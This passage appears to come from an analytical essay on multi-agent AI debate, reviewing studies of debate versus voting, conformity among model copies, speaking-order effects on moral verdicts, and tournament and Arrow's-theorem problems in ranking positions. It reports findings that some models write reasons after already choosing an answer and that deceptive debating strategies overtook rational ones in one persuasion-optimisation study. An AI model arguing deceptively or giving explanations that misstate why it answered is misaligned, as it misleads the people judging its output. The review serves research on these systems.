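Kaesberg and colleagues also varied the number of debaters and rounds on StrategyQA. Accuracy rose slightly as the number of debaters increased from one to ten. It fell slightly as the number of rounds increased from one to ten, apart from an unexplained jump at the end. This is roughly what we would expect if most of the benefit comes from collecting several answers.

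In Kaesberg and colleagues' standard set-up, the debaters spoke in turn, and later speakers often just polished the first speaker's draft. Making every debater write its own draft first raised accuracy by 3.3 points. Banning discussion, so that each debater saw only the solutions from the previous round, raised it by 7.4 points over the corresponding baseline. Asking debaters to be more critical made their answers just as varied but raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, so variety alone can't explain the gains.

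### Giving both sides the same budget

A debate among three models over three rounds produces nine answers, so the fairest way to test whether the discussion helped seems to be to compare it with a vote among nine independent answers. Ferreira and colleagues made this comparison with 23 openly available models, including some that reason at length before answering. They used relatively small models because the strongest ones get nearly everything right on these tests, which leaves little room for debate to improve the results.

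Across arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and commonsense questions, a single model averaged 80.4%, the debate 84.4% and the nine-answer vote 84.8%. Debate and vote were statistically indistinguishable on three of the four, and the vote scored 2.3 points higher on the commonsense questions. The vote also required far less computation, because the models don't have to process one another's replies.

Using different models did not make debate better than independent answers on average. Ferreira and colleagues assembled 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with nine independent answers from the same three models. The debates scored 1.04 points lower on average (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61). They won 83 of 320 comparisons, and the median difference was zero.

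Debating was evidently more useful than just counting the opening answers, but no more useful than generating six more independent answers. In a follow-up with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% on the opening answers to 87.2% after one exchange, and further rounds added nothing. More answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. When the opening majority was wrong, mixed teams overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models.

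Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that may affect other studies. Models that reason at length write long replies, so after a few rounds the transcript can exceed a model's text limit without any warning. Debate looked 1.8 points worse than the vote before they corrected for this, and level with it afterwards.

Other work from 2026 found at best a small advantage for debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate only slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. *HCP-MAD* (2026) describes a system that adds more debate when the early answers disagree, and reports a score of 54.04% on GPQA, against 52.53% for a simple majority vote. The difference is only three questions if the test had 198, which fits those percentages. The vote also may not have had the same budget.

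None of these comparisons clearly favors debate when both methods use the same amount of compute. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) lists several studies in which a single model that corrected itself or reasoned for longer matched or beat a debate using the same compute. As models get better at reasoning alone, debate also has to outperform a single model.

### When there is no answer key

The accuracy figures from these experiments don't apply to the question about future people, because it has no answer key. Some of the mathematics still applies.

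Suppose a government department puts the question to five copies of one model, which chooses position A (equal weight) with probability 0.4, B (a discount) with probability 0.3 and C (only a duty to avoid grave harm) with probability 0.3. These are the same probabilities as before, and the earlier calculation didn't depend on the first answer being right. If the copies only count answers, their expected belief in each position doesn't change, but in a single debate their belief in A can move to between 0.27 and 0.60 after one exchange. They all move together because every copy receives the same answers. If all five shift towards A, for example, the department could mistake chance variation in the opening answers for persuasion.

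A very large vote has the opposite problem, because three hundred copies would return A about 96% of the time even though each copy picks A only 40% of the time. This helps with arithmetic if the model's most common answer is usually right, but on a moral question it reliably shows only which position the model favours.

The improvements to debate also depend on the answer key to different degrees. Zhu and colleagues rewarded models for being confident when they were right, which requires knowing which answers are right. Researchers could train the models on science questions and hope that the habit carries over to ethics, but a model whose confidence matches its accuracy in chemistry may not be as well calibrated on moral questions. Choosing varied opening answers doesn't need a key and might help bring C into the discussion. But this method can only choose among answers the model produces,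 so it can't introduce D if none of the ten candidates defends it.

Choi and colleagues' set of chatbot replies comes closest of these tests to a question of value, because the "right" answer is the reply people had preferred. A coin toss would score 50%. Qwen scored 48.7% with a vote and 50.7% with its best debate, and Llama scored 49.7% and 54.0%. GPT-4 did slightly better, at 56.1% with a vote and 55.8% with its best debate. The Llama result favours debate, but a difference of about four points on 300 pairs could be chance. Even a clear win for debate would have shown only that it helps predict people's preferences.

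Kaesberg and colleagues offer a hint about questions that may have no single answer. One of their reading tests includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, which the debaters are supposed to notice. Consensus did better than voting on those questions, and stricter forms of consensus did better still. A missing fact in a passage is very different from a moral disagreement, but a consensus rule at least lets a group fail to agree, whereas most votes produce a winner however divided the voters are.

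The department would probably learn more from the count of independent opening answers than from the verdict after a debate. If two copies choose A, two choose B and one chooses C, the department can see that the model doesn't consistently give one answer, which it couldn't tell from a verdict of "A". The arguments in the transcript might also be useful, but somebody would have to read and weigh them, so the debate would need a judge again.

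## How debaters pull one another towards agreement

Suppose the government department lets its five copies read one another's answers. Two began with position A (equal weight for future people), two with B (a discount) and one with C (only a duty to avoid grave harm). After one exchange, all five defend A. This agreement may be much weaker evidence for A than five separate endorsements would be, depending on why the other three copies switched.

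### Three reasons to change an answer

The copy that went from C to A may have found another copy's argument persuasive. Or it may have conformed, which means adopting an answer because others hold it and not because of their reasons. Or it may simply have reconsidered, and would have switched to A if asked again in private. In all three cases, the record shows C in the first round and A in the second.

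Conforming is sometimes reasonable. If four colleagues add up a column of figures and all get the same total, someone who gets a different one has good reason to suspect she made a mistake, even before she sees their working. But their agreement is weaker evidence the less independent they are, and copies of one model have little independence from each other.

A debater that switches its answer usually gives reasons whether or not an argument persuaded it, so the transcript is poor evidence of why it switched. Experimenters therefore rerun the debate with some information withheld. If debaters answer again without seeing anyone else's replies, any changes come from their own reconsideration. If they see the others' answers but not the reasons, arguments can't explain any additional changes. Changes that appear only when debaters see the full replies are the most likely to result from persuasion.

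### Near-unanimity after one round

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, made these comparisons with seven models from seven providers. Shu calls the models judges, but they behave like debaters here, since they read one another and revise. Each judge had to say whether each of 600 short AI-written programs was correct, and Shu checked the verdicts by running every program through a full set of tests. The first round was blind. In each of three later rounds, every judge saw the other six verdicts, in random order and without names, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each.

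Shu could follow 291 programs through all four rounds. The judges were unanimous on 39.5% of them in the blind round, 95.2% after one exchange, and 99.3% after two more rounds. Meanwhile, the accuracy of the majority verdict rose from 91.8% to 92.4%, a difference of two programs.

Shu repeated the first exchange under several conditions to find out what had produced the agreement. The table covers the 280 programs with usable replies in every condition.

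| What the judges saw before answering again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| (Blind first round) | 43.2% |
| Nothing from the other judges | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| The others' real verdicts, no reasons | 89.6% |
| The others' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

Asking the judges to reconsider carefully, without seeing anyone else's response, reproduced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity. Showing them others' verdicts without the reasons reproduced 91.5%. Adding the reasons contributed another 4.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1), so arguments played a small part in bringing this panel to agreement.

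Roughly the same share of verdicts changed in every condition, between 10.4% and 11.8%, and a judge that would have reconsidered anyway may still follow the majority when there is one. So these figures don't quite show that four-fifths of the agreement came from judges reconsidering on their own and the rest from the influence of other judges. In one case, a judge correctly found a bug but then dropped its objection, writing that "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

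Shu makes more of the direction of the changes than the design can support. After the real exchange, 96.3% of the changes went towards the majority that the judge had just seen. But there were only two possible verdicts, so any dissenter who changed its verdict joined the majority, whatever the cause. With random verdicts the figure was 89.5%, but Shu drew each random verdict as "correct" with probability 0.82, so about 99% of the panels that weren't tied showed a majority for "correct". The judges may have moved from "incorrect" to "correct" for some other reason than following the random verdicts. The six-point gap between a second look alone and a second look with bare verdicts is better evidence of conformity.

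### What the split votes were worth

Even if accuracy barely changed, the lost disagreement matters to anyone who has to check the panel's work. In the blind round on all 600 programs, majorities of four to three were right 65.3% of the time and larger majorities 85.5%, so a checker with limited time should start with the narrow votes.

Shu measured the loss by replacing one judge's vote with the result of a quick, fallible check that ran a fifth of a program's tests. A single vote can change a majority of seven only when the split is four to three. Replacing each of the seven judges in turn on each of the 291 programs makes 2,037 substitutions. Eight of them changed the panel's verdict before the exchange, and none did after one exchange. All eight changes were improvements, but they involved only two programs.

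The panel got 24 of the 291 programs wrong in the blind round, and 16 of those errors came with at least one dissenting vote. Three rounds later it got 22 wrong, all unanimously. Shu describes this as the loss of a warning signal, but the signal was already weak on these programs. In the blind round, the judges split on 176 of them, and the majority was wrong on 9% of those, compared with 7% of the 115 they agreed on. A split vote was a much better warning across the full 600 programs, but many of the programs that made it so had dropped out.

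Programs with closely divided votes were more likely to drop out. Shu permanently removed a program once one judge's reply contained no readable verdict, which eliminated 277 programs in the first exchange. Of these, 31.1% had begun with a four-to-three vote, compared with 3.7% of those that stayed. The panel had been right about 70.8% of the dropped programs and 92.0% of the others. Comparing all 600 programs before the exchange with the survivors afterwards would have overstated the rise in unanimity by about 13 points, so Shu was right to follow a fixed set. One model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 failures, but the pattern was the same without it (55.4% unanimous before, 95.3% after). However, the fixed set covers only 298 programs, so the experiment provides little evidence about the most contested half, where an exchange of arguments might have done the most good or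 harm.

Checking a panel's answer after the debate can also lower accuracy. Shu cites an experiment in *Minority Sentinel* (He and colleagues, 2026) in which a language model read the whole debate and could overturn the majority. Only 42.7% of its reversals were correct, and accuracy fell by 1.37 points. A classifier that He and colleagues trained to intervene cautiously was right in 81.2% of its reversals. Shu suspects that the language model did badly because debate had already removed the disagreement that might have guided it, but this is a conjecture, since the two studies used different tasks and models.

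### Corrections as well as mistakes

Agreement can also spread a right answer. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, asked five copies of GPT-4o 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions and kept the 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered those questions again in three separate runs, with 5,200 cases per run: alone, after seeing the others' answers without reasons, and after seeing them with reasons.

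In 37% of cases, the copy changed its answer when it was alone. Hao and colleagues looked for conformity only in the other 3,277 cases. They counted a copy as conforming if it adopted another copy's answer after seeing the answers without reasons, which happened in 960 cases (29.3%). In another 487, the copy switched only when the answers came with reasons.

Even 29.3% is probably a little high, because GPT-4o's answers vary from one run to the next. On another test, identical questions asked in isolation produced different answers 22.4% of the time, so a copy that kept its answer in one run may have changed it by chance in another. Any estimate of conformity also depends on what the experimenter counts as ordinary second thoughts. On that same test, telling the model to "answer again" changed 8.8% of answers, while explicitly asking it to reconsider changed 16.7%.

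The changes didn't all do harm:

| Kind of change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second thoughts alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| After bare answers (conformity) | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only after reasons | 146 | 166 | 175 |

In the last two rows, persuasion did worse than conformity, the opposite of what we would expect if persuasion were the healthier way to change one's mind. The comparison isn't quite fair to persuasion, because the last row includes only cases in which debaters had kept their answers both after reconsidering alone and after seeing the others' answers without reasons. But the results don't support the idea that debaters who respond to reasons will mostly respond to good ones.

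Among the copies that began wrong and stayed wrong when working alone, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11.3% faced a majority that had it. Hao and colleagues then set the peers' answers themselves. The copy ended up right 5.6% of the time when none of its four peers was correct, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were, and 89.2% when three were. A single correct peer made little difference, which suggests that a lone copy defending C would struggle to persuade the others.

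On the disputed questions, individual copies were more accurate after reading the full replies than after reconsidering alone (45.9% against 42.2%). But the group's majority was right on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions under both conditions, because the exchange corrected 107 group verdicts and made another 107 wrong. The exchange also used 57% more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

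Results from weaker models are worse. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) put GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B into groups of three and found that debaters switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. When one Llama debated with two copies of the weaker Mistral, the group's accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, fell from 40% to 28%. A debater was most likely to abandon a right answer when nobody else had given it. Some groups improved, including one with a copy of each model, which rose from 57.8% to 63.4% on MMLU.

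Wynn and colleagues didn't test the same debaters alone, so some of the damage may come from reconsidering an answer rather than from the debate. There is reason to suspect this for Llama in particular, because it got worse when it reconsidered by itself in an experiment that traced influence from one debater to another.

### When the answer comes before the reasons

In that experiment, reported in *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tried to find when a debater changes its mind. They tested three small open models, with three copies of the same model in each debate, on 2,400 questions, 800 of them about values and moral judgement. They made a debater answer just after it had read the others' replies, before it had written any reasoning of its own.

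With Qwen3.5-9B, this forced answer already matched the eventual new answer in 65.4% of the cases where the debater changed its mind, compared with 22.3% when debaters reconsidered alone. The gap was similar for Gemma (48.5% against 12.6%) and smaller for Llama (52.4% against 35.4%). In many cases, the reasoning in the transcript came after the choice it was supposed to explain. If a copy writes that it now supports A because distance doesn't make a harm less bad, the department can assess that argument, but it shouldn't assume that the argument changed the copy's mind.

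Reading reasons did matter, however. Batra and colleagues split each incoming message into its answer and its reasoning, and measured how far each part shifted the reader's preference. The reasoning alone moved Qwen's preference about twice as far as the answer alone, and on the moral questions it accounted for 66% to 70% of the combined effect in all three models. Shu's panel had gained much less from reasons. One difference is that Shu cut each judge's reasoning to 400 characters. Another is that Batra and colleagues removed only the line with the final answer, and a reader can often guess the answer from the rest, so some of the effect they measured for reasoning may come from the answer.

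Bad reasons can also persuade debaters. In another part of their study, Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o a single peer that endorsed a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted that answer in 64.4% of cases when the peer gave no argument, and in 87.0% when the peer added a plausible false one. These rates are much higher than in ordinary debates because the researchers picked questions on which GPT-4o was known to be vulnerable. Adding the false argument also raised the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (from 20.0% to 37.2%) and Qwen3-Plus (from 23.4% to 54.4%).

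When Batra and colleagues ran debates for twelve rounds, 94–99% of the groups that had started out divided ended up unanimous, compared with about 36% when members reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. In three-round debates, unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than with solo reconsideration, although debate was slightly more accurate than a vote on the opening answers. When a group that had started with a two-to-one split became unanimous, it settled on the majority's original answer 73–83% of the time, so a dissenter may sometimes prevail.

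To express how much evidence such agreement provides, Batra and colleagues calculate how many independent voters three debaters are worth. Write ρ for the correlation between one debater's being right and another's. Then

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

If the debaters' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the three debaters count as three voters. If ρ is 0.5 they count as 1.5, and if they are always right or wrong together they count as one. After twelve rounds of debate the three counted as between 1.02 and 1.07 voters, compared with between 1.70 and 2.10 after twelve rounds of solo reconsideration. The department should therefore count its five endorsements of A as roughly one. This doesn't prove that the debate did harm, because a perfect debate, in which everybody accepted the best argument, would also end near one.

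### Who speaks first on a moral question

All these studies score answers against an answer key, at least in part. The closest evidence on disputed moral questions comes from *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2026). GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated 1,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit community where people describe a quarrel and ask who was to blame. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose the posts on which commenters disagreed most. The models had up to four rounds to agree on one of five verdicts: the writer is at fault, the writer isn't, everybody is, nobody is, or the post gives too little information.

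In the simultaneous protocol, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini, while the other two models changed theirs in 28–41%.

GPT-4.1 behaved very differently when the debaters took turns. It and Claude agreed within the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude opened, but only about 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did. When they answered simultaneously, they had agreed at once on 66% of the dilemmas. So going second moved GPT-4.1 towards the other model's verdict and, if anything, moved Claude away from it.

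Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate these tendencies. It gives each possible verdict *v* a score, and a higher score makes the verdict more likely:

score(*v*) = *θ* + *φ* + *α* · [same as own last verdict] + *γ*<sub>prev</sub> · *n*<sub>prev</sub> + *γ*<sub>within</sub> · *n*<sub>within</sub>

*θ* is the debater's general tendency to choose that verdict, and *φ* is how well the verdict suits the particular dilemma. The term *α* is inertia, a bonus for the verdict the debater gave in the previous round. The last two terms measure conformity by counting how often the verdict has come up in previous rounds (*n*<sub>prev</sub>) and how many debaters have already given it in the current round (*n*<sub>within</sub>). In a simultaneous debate, *n*<sub>within</sub> is always zero.

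The table gives the estimates as odds ratios. Each ratio is the factor by which a term multiplies the odds of a verdict, so a value of 1 means no effect.

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | 8.31 | 4.39 | 2.76 |
| Conformity to previous rounds | 1.30 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Conformity within the round | 9.20 | 1.03 | 5.21 |

Suppose GPT-4.1, answering first, would have a 20% chance of saying that nobody is to blame. Each earlier speaker who gives that verdict multiplies the odds by 9.2, so the chance would rise to about 70% after one such speaker and about 95% after two. For Claude, it would stay close to 20%.

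The figures also explain how GPT-4.1 can be both the most stubborn and the most compliant of the three models. In a simultaneous debate, it commits to a verdict before it hears the others, and its inertia makes it stick to that verdict. When it speaks second in the opening round, it has no verdict to defend yet, so it is more easily swayed by the first speaker.

"Conformity" is broader here than in the work of Hao and colleagues. The earlier speakers explained their verdicts, so a debater persuaded by an explanation also counts as conforming. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that debaters who came to agree on a verdict also came to cite more of the same values. This might be a sign of persuasion, but the debaters might equally have written reasons to fit the verdict afterwards, as many of those studied by Batra and colleagues seem to have done. The exact sizes are also uncertain because they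 shifted when Sachdeva and van Nuenen added further terms, although the differences between the models remained largely the same.

When all three models took turns, nearly every debate ended in agreement, and the speaking order affected what they agreed on. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, over 70% of the dilemmas ended with the verdict GPT-4.1 already favoured, that the writer was not at fault. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. GPT-4.1 also changed its mind more often when it spoke directly after Claude. Whoever sets the order can therefore influence who gets the blame without changing the post or the instructions. The data cannot show which order produced better verdicts.

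The effect of speaking order varies by model. DeepSeek-V3.2 had about as much inertia as GPT-4.1, but an earlier speaker's verdict roughly halved the odds that DeepSeek would give the same one. Sachdeva and van Nuenen warn that their findings may not carry over to newer models, which reason at length before answering and have already overtaken the ones they tested. They also ran each debate only once. The ranking of the three models is therefore mainly of historical interest, but a model's inertia under one protocol probably still doesn't predict its behaviour under another.

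### Keeping the first answers

The easiest remedy is for the organiser to hold a blind first round and record the answers. Shu recommends running any outside check before the judges see one another's answers or reconsider their own. When Shu let the test results overturn only narrow majorities, accuracy rose by 0.69 points in the blind round. In later rounds, the rule never overturned a verdict.

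A blind round preserves disagreement but doesn't resolve it. It also can't reveal a mistake that everyone makes from the start, which accounted for eight of the 24 errors in Shu's first round. Shu could also consult program tests, and the department has nothing similar for A, B and C. The department can still report the original split beside the final verdict.

A model's first answer in a debate can differ from the one it gives on its own, even though it hasn't yet seen the other debaters' answers. Gemini found the writer blameless in about 27% of the Reddit dilemmas when asked by itself, but in about 51% in the first round of a simultaneous debate. The debate instructions alone seem to have changed its answers. GPT-4.1's and Claude's answers changed much less.

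### Telling debaters to resist

Another approach is to ask the debaters to think for themselves. Wynn and colleagues told their debaters to maximise a payoff that they would earn for each correct answer. This didn't significantly reduce the number of correct answers they abandoned, and in many cases the number went up.

Hao and colleagues predicted which copies were most likely to follow their peers and gave the most susceptible fifth a prompt that encouraged independence. In that group, harmful switches fell by 1.44 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.12, with no detectable change in accuracy. The prompt protected wrong answers as well as right ones because the prediction identified copies that were likely to switch, but not whether switching would help them. When Hao and colleagues used the answer key to select only copies that had started out right, the same kind of prompt raised accuracy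 in the high-risk group by 14.63 points.

An organiser can apparently also make a panel look more united by instructing debaters to seek consensus. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told debaters to value consensus as much as correctness, all three models revised more often, with the largest increase in GPT-4.1. The share of debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini that ended without agreement fell from 17.4% to 7.3%.

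### Choosing who reads whom

An organiser can limit what debaters see instead of asking them to resist one another. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) built a system that decides after each round which replies each debater will read next. A program first measures how similar the debaters' conclusions and reasoning are. A small trained network uses those measurements to choose which replies to pass on, and a second network adjusts how much randomness goes into each debater's next answer. The debating models themselves don't change.

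With Qwen3-8B, this system averaged 72.3% on four sets of maths problems, compared with 65.3% for ordinary debate, and used about a third of the tokens. On four sets of general and scientific questions, it scored 73.7%, compared with 65.5%. It also beat a plain vote on both groups of questions, though the vote used even fewer tokens. The gains were similar in size with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

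Wu and colleagues attribute these large improvements to a reduction in blind conformity, but that is an inference, because their main comparisons measure accuracy and cost. The bigger obstacle for moral questions is that training rewards the two networks when the debate ends in the correct answer. The networks did carry over from easy maths problems to harder ones, but nobody can train them in the same way on what we owe future people. If the reward were instead agreement with a group of philosophers, for example, the system would learn to withhold replies that led debaters to other conclusions.

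### Putting the right answer last

Since position affects influence, an organiser could also try to give the most influential positions to debaters with the correct answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, put those debaters last, both in the speaking order and in the list of replies that the others read. On two sets of logic and geometry puzzles, this raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model by 22.8 points and that of GPT-4o-mini by 3.2 to 4.0 points.

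The method needs the answer in advance, so it mostly shows how much order can matter. For practical use, Zhang and colleagues propose counting, after each round, how many other debaters share each debater's answer, and putting the debater with the most support last. On the logic puzzles, this gained 8.8 points with the small Qwen model, 3.6 with a larger one and 2.0 with GPT-4o-mini.

Like a vote, the stand-in depends on the most popular answer usually being right. On the question about future people, it would give the most influential place to whichever position the model already favours, so C would speak last only if it had already won over the others. Zhang and colleagues also report that, under ideal conditions, half as many debaters can reverse an outcome. An organiser could use this to promote a preferred answer as easily as a correct one.

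Shuffling the speakers doesn't solve the accuracy problem, as Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between random and fixed orders. But it does make it harder for an organiser to choose the winner by choosing the order. With three debaters, the department could run all six possible orders, which would take six times as much work as a single debate. If A won in every order, the order probably didn't decide the result. If A won in four and B in two, the fixed-order verdict would have depended partly on which order the department chose.

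## Contests between pairs of positions

Debaters can't drift into agreement if each has to defend one position throughout. The government department could assign a debater to each of A, B, C and D and have them debate two at a time. Each debate would keep the advantages of a two-sided contest, but the department would still have to decide which positions to pair and how to combine the results.

### Three ways to schedule the debates

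In an all-pairs contest, every position debates every other. In a knockout, the loser of each debate drops out and the last position left wins. A Swiss tournament, a format borrowed from chess, runs for a fixed number of rounds and eliminates no positions. Each round pairs positions with similar records, and the position with the best record at the end wins.

| Format | Debates for *N* positions | *N* = 6 | *N* = 16 |
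|---|---|---|---|
| All-pairs | *N*(*N* − 1)/2 | 15 | 120 |
| Knockout | *N* − 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Swiss | (*N*/2) × log<sub>2</sub> *N*, with the logarithm rounded up | 9 | 32 |

The logarithm is the number of times you can halve *N* before you reach one. It is 4 for sixteen positions and about 2.6 for six, so six positions need three rounds.

A knockout needs few debates because each one removes a position, but it gives the department the least information. With 16 positions, the winner has met only four of the other 15, and 105 of the 120 possible pairs never meet. The losing finalist may not be second best, since a stronger position may have lost to the winner in the first round. A Swiss tournament gives every position several chances, but with 16 positions it still leaves out 88 pairs.

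An all-pairs contest includes every pair of positions, but the department still loses information if it reports only how many debates each position won. Two positions with the same number of wins may have won by very different margins, and the count doesn't show which of them beat the other.

### A cycle among A, B and C

This example leaves out D (no duty to future people) for now. The judge compares two positions on each of three considerations and picks the one that does better on at least two.

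| Consideration | Ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | A > B > C | A treats everybody alike, B counts all of future people's interests but for less, and C ignores most of them |
| Ease of use | B > C > A | Finance ministries already discount, and a ban on grave harm is easier to add to a budget than full weight for everybody to come |
| Protection from disaster | C > A > B | C forbids grave harm outright, A weighs it in full, and B shrinks it to a seventh or a fiftieth |

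A beats B by 2 to 1 because it does better on impartiality and protection. B beats C by 2 to 1 because it does better on impartiality and ease of use. But C beats A by 2 to 1 because it does better on ease of use and protection. The results form a cycle in which every position loses once, even though each consideration ranks the three positions consistently.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) works through the same pattern with three voters instead of three considerations, and credits the Marquis de Condorcet with discovering it in 1785. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace the idea further back, to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections.

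### Setting the bracket

In a knockout with three positions, two of them debate first and the third waits for the winner. With the judge above, there are three possible brackets:

| First debate | Who goes through | Final | Overall winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The position held back until the final always wins. An organiser who wants B to win only has to schedule C against A first. This works even with fair motions, equally good debaters and an honest judge. A is eliminated in the first debate, so nobody sees the debate that B would have lost.

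Adding D doesn't help. If D loses to all three others, whichever position meets D in the first round wins the knockout. Drawing the bracket at random would stop the organiser from choosing the winner, but the winner would still depend on the draw.

However, the organiser can't use the schedule to eliminate a position that beats every other position in a direct debate, because that position wins every possible bracket. This assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. If she picks the better position 88% of the time, independently in each debate, the best position survives three rounds about 68% of the time and four rounds about 60%. In an all-pairs contest, the best position can lose a debate to one mistaken verdict without being eliminated.

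### Picking a favourite from the full list

Showing the judges all four positions and asking each for a favourite would be much simpler. If 100 judges divided in the same proportions as the undecided judge's confidence earlier, A would win with 30 votes, ahead of B with 27, C with 23 and D with 20.

Suppose these judges see the positions as a line, running from the one that demands most of people alive today (A) to the one that demands least (D), and that each prefers positions closer to her own favourite. The judges who favour C or D then prefer B to A, so B would beat A by 70 to 30 in a direct debate. B would also beat C by 57 to 43, and D by at least as much. B wins every debate but loses the count of favourites because the 70 judges who prefer B to A divide their votes among B, C and D, an effect called vote splitting.

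Adding a near-duplicate position can change the winner. Somebody proposes A2, under which future people count equally as far as we can predict how our choices affect them, and 12 of A's 30 supporters slightly prefer it. The count becomes 27 for B, 23 for C, 20 for D, 18 for A and 12 for A2. B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Here the duplicate helps B, which wins its direct debates, but an organiser could also add a duplicate to make such a position lose.

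A direct debate between A and B gives the same result whether or not A2 is on the list, which is a good reason to prefer pairs. Eric Maskin, an economist who shared a Nobel prize for work on the design of institutions, argues that choosing winners by pairwise comparison is better than plurality voting, runoffs or ranked-choice voting. However, if winners are chosen by counting wins, duplicates can still change the result when there is a cycle. A, B and C each have one win in the example above. Suppose we add C2, a slightly worse copy of C that loses to C and otherwise does exactly as C does. B and C now have two wins each and A still has one, so A is no longer tied for first.

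### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure could do better. His theorem covers procedures that take several rankings of the same alternatives and combine them into one overall ranking. He set five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in roughly this form:

1. The procedure works for any combination of individual rankings.
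2. The result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If every individual ranking puts *x* above *y*, so does the overall ranking.
4. No one individual's preferences always decide the result.
5. The overall order of *x* and *y* depends only on how the individual rankings order *x* and *y*.

With three or more alternatives and at least two people to satisfy, no procedure meets all five conditions. An all-pairs contest decided by majority breaks the second, as the cycle shows. Having each judge vote for her favourite breaks the fifth. Suppose A2 had been on the list from the start and all 30 of A's supporters ranked it just below A, so that A won with 30 votes. If 12 of them swap A and A2, A loses 12 votes and B overtakes it, even though no judge has changed how she ranks A relative to B.

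The department could also give up one of the other conditions. Letting impartiality settle everything would break the fourth. If the department could assume that all the judges rank the positions by closeness along one shared line, it would drop the first condition, and majority verdicts would then never form a cycle. The cycle above was possible only because the considerations involved don't all order the positions along one line, and moral considerations often seem not to.

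Arrow's theorem shows only that no procedure for combining rankings can meet the conditions for every possible set of rankings. It doesn't imply that a cycle will occur in any particular contest, that all procedures are equally bad, or that the question has no right answer. It doesn't apply to a judge who forms one ranking of her own without combining several.

Arrow's theorem also assumes that the procedure uses only the order of the alternatives, not how much better one is than another. A judge might think that C's advantage over A in preventing disasters matters far more than anything ease of use could contribute, but the procedure can't take that into account. Arrow left out strength of preference because he saw no sensible way to add one person's to another's, and it may be no easier to put impartiality and disaster prevention on a common scale. The economist Amartya Sen later extended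 the framework to include strength of preference.

The theorem does not apply to a choice between two options, because no third option can complete a cycle or affect the comparison. Simple majority voting then meets all five conditions. This is an advantage of binary debate when the question has only two answers. When there are more than two, a knockout can go wrong even though each debate offers only two options.

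### Tournaments that rank debaters

Many tournaments in AI research rank the debaters rather than the positions they argue for. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, ran Swiss tournaments among debating strategies. Each strategy was a prompt that told a model how to argue, for example rationally or by appealing to authority or emotion. They started with 35 prompts, for which an all-pairs contest would take 595 match-ups and the Swiss formula gives about 105. In each generation, they discarded the weaker half of the strategies and had a model write new variants of the rest.

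The debates followed the same set-up as Khan and colleagues' experiment, with two possible answers and stories hidden from the judge. The strategies swapped sides so that neither benefited from defending the easier answer. In one set of runs, strategies with higher ratings also got the judge to the right answer more often (a correlation of 0.89). In another, rational strategies led for most of the 20 generations before deceptive ones overtook them at the end.

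Swapping sides is a sensible way to compare debaters, but it averages out the differences between positions, which are what the department wants to measure. To rank positions, the department should give each one equally able debaters or rotate the same debaters through all of them. Otherwise, C might lose because its debater was weak.

Reedi and colleagues also used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If two strategies have ratings *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub>, the chance that the first wins is

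1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>2</sub> − *R*<sub>1</sub>)/400</sup>)

This places everybody on a single scale, which cannot represent a cycle. A, B and C would all get the same rating, so the formula would predict a 50% chance of winning for either side in each debate, although the judge favours one side by 2 to 1 every time.

### Tournaments that rank answers

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments* (Guan and Du, 2026) comes closer to ranking positions. A model wrote eight candidate solutions to a problem, which then competed in a knockout tournament. Five AI judges compared each pair, each on a different aspect such as logical soundness or factual accuracy, with nobody arguing for either solution. The solution with more votes advanced. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and when its two answers conflicted, its vote went to one of the solutions at random.

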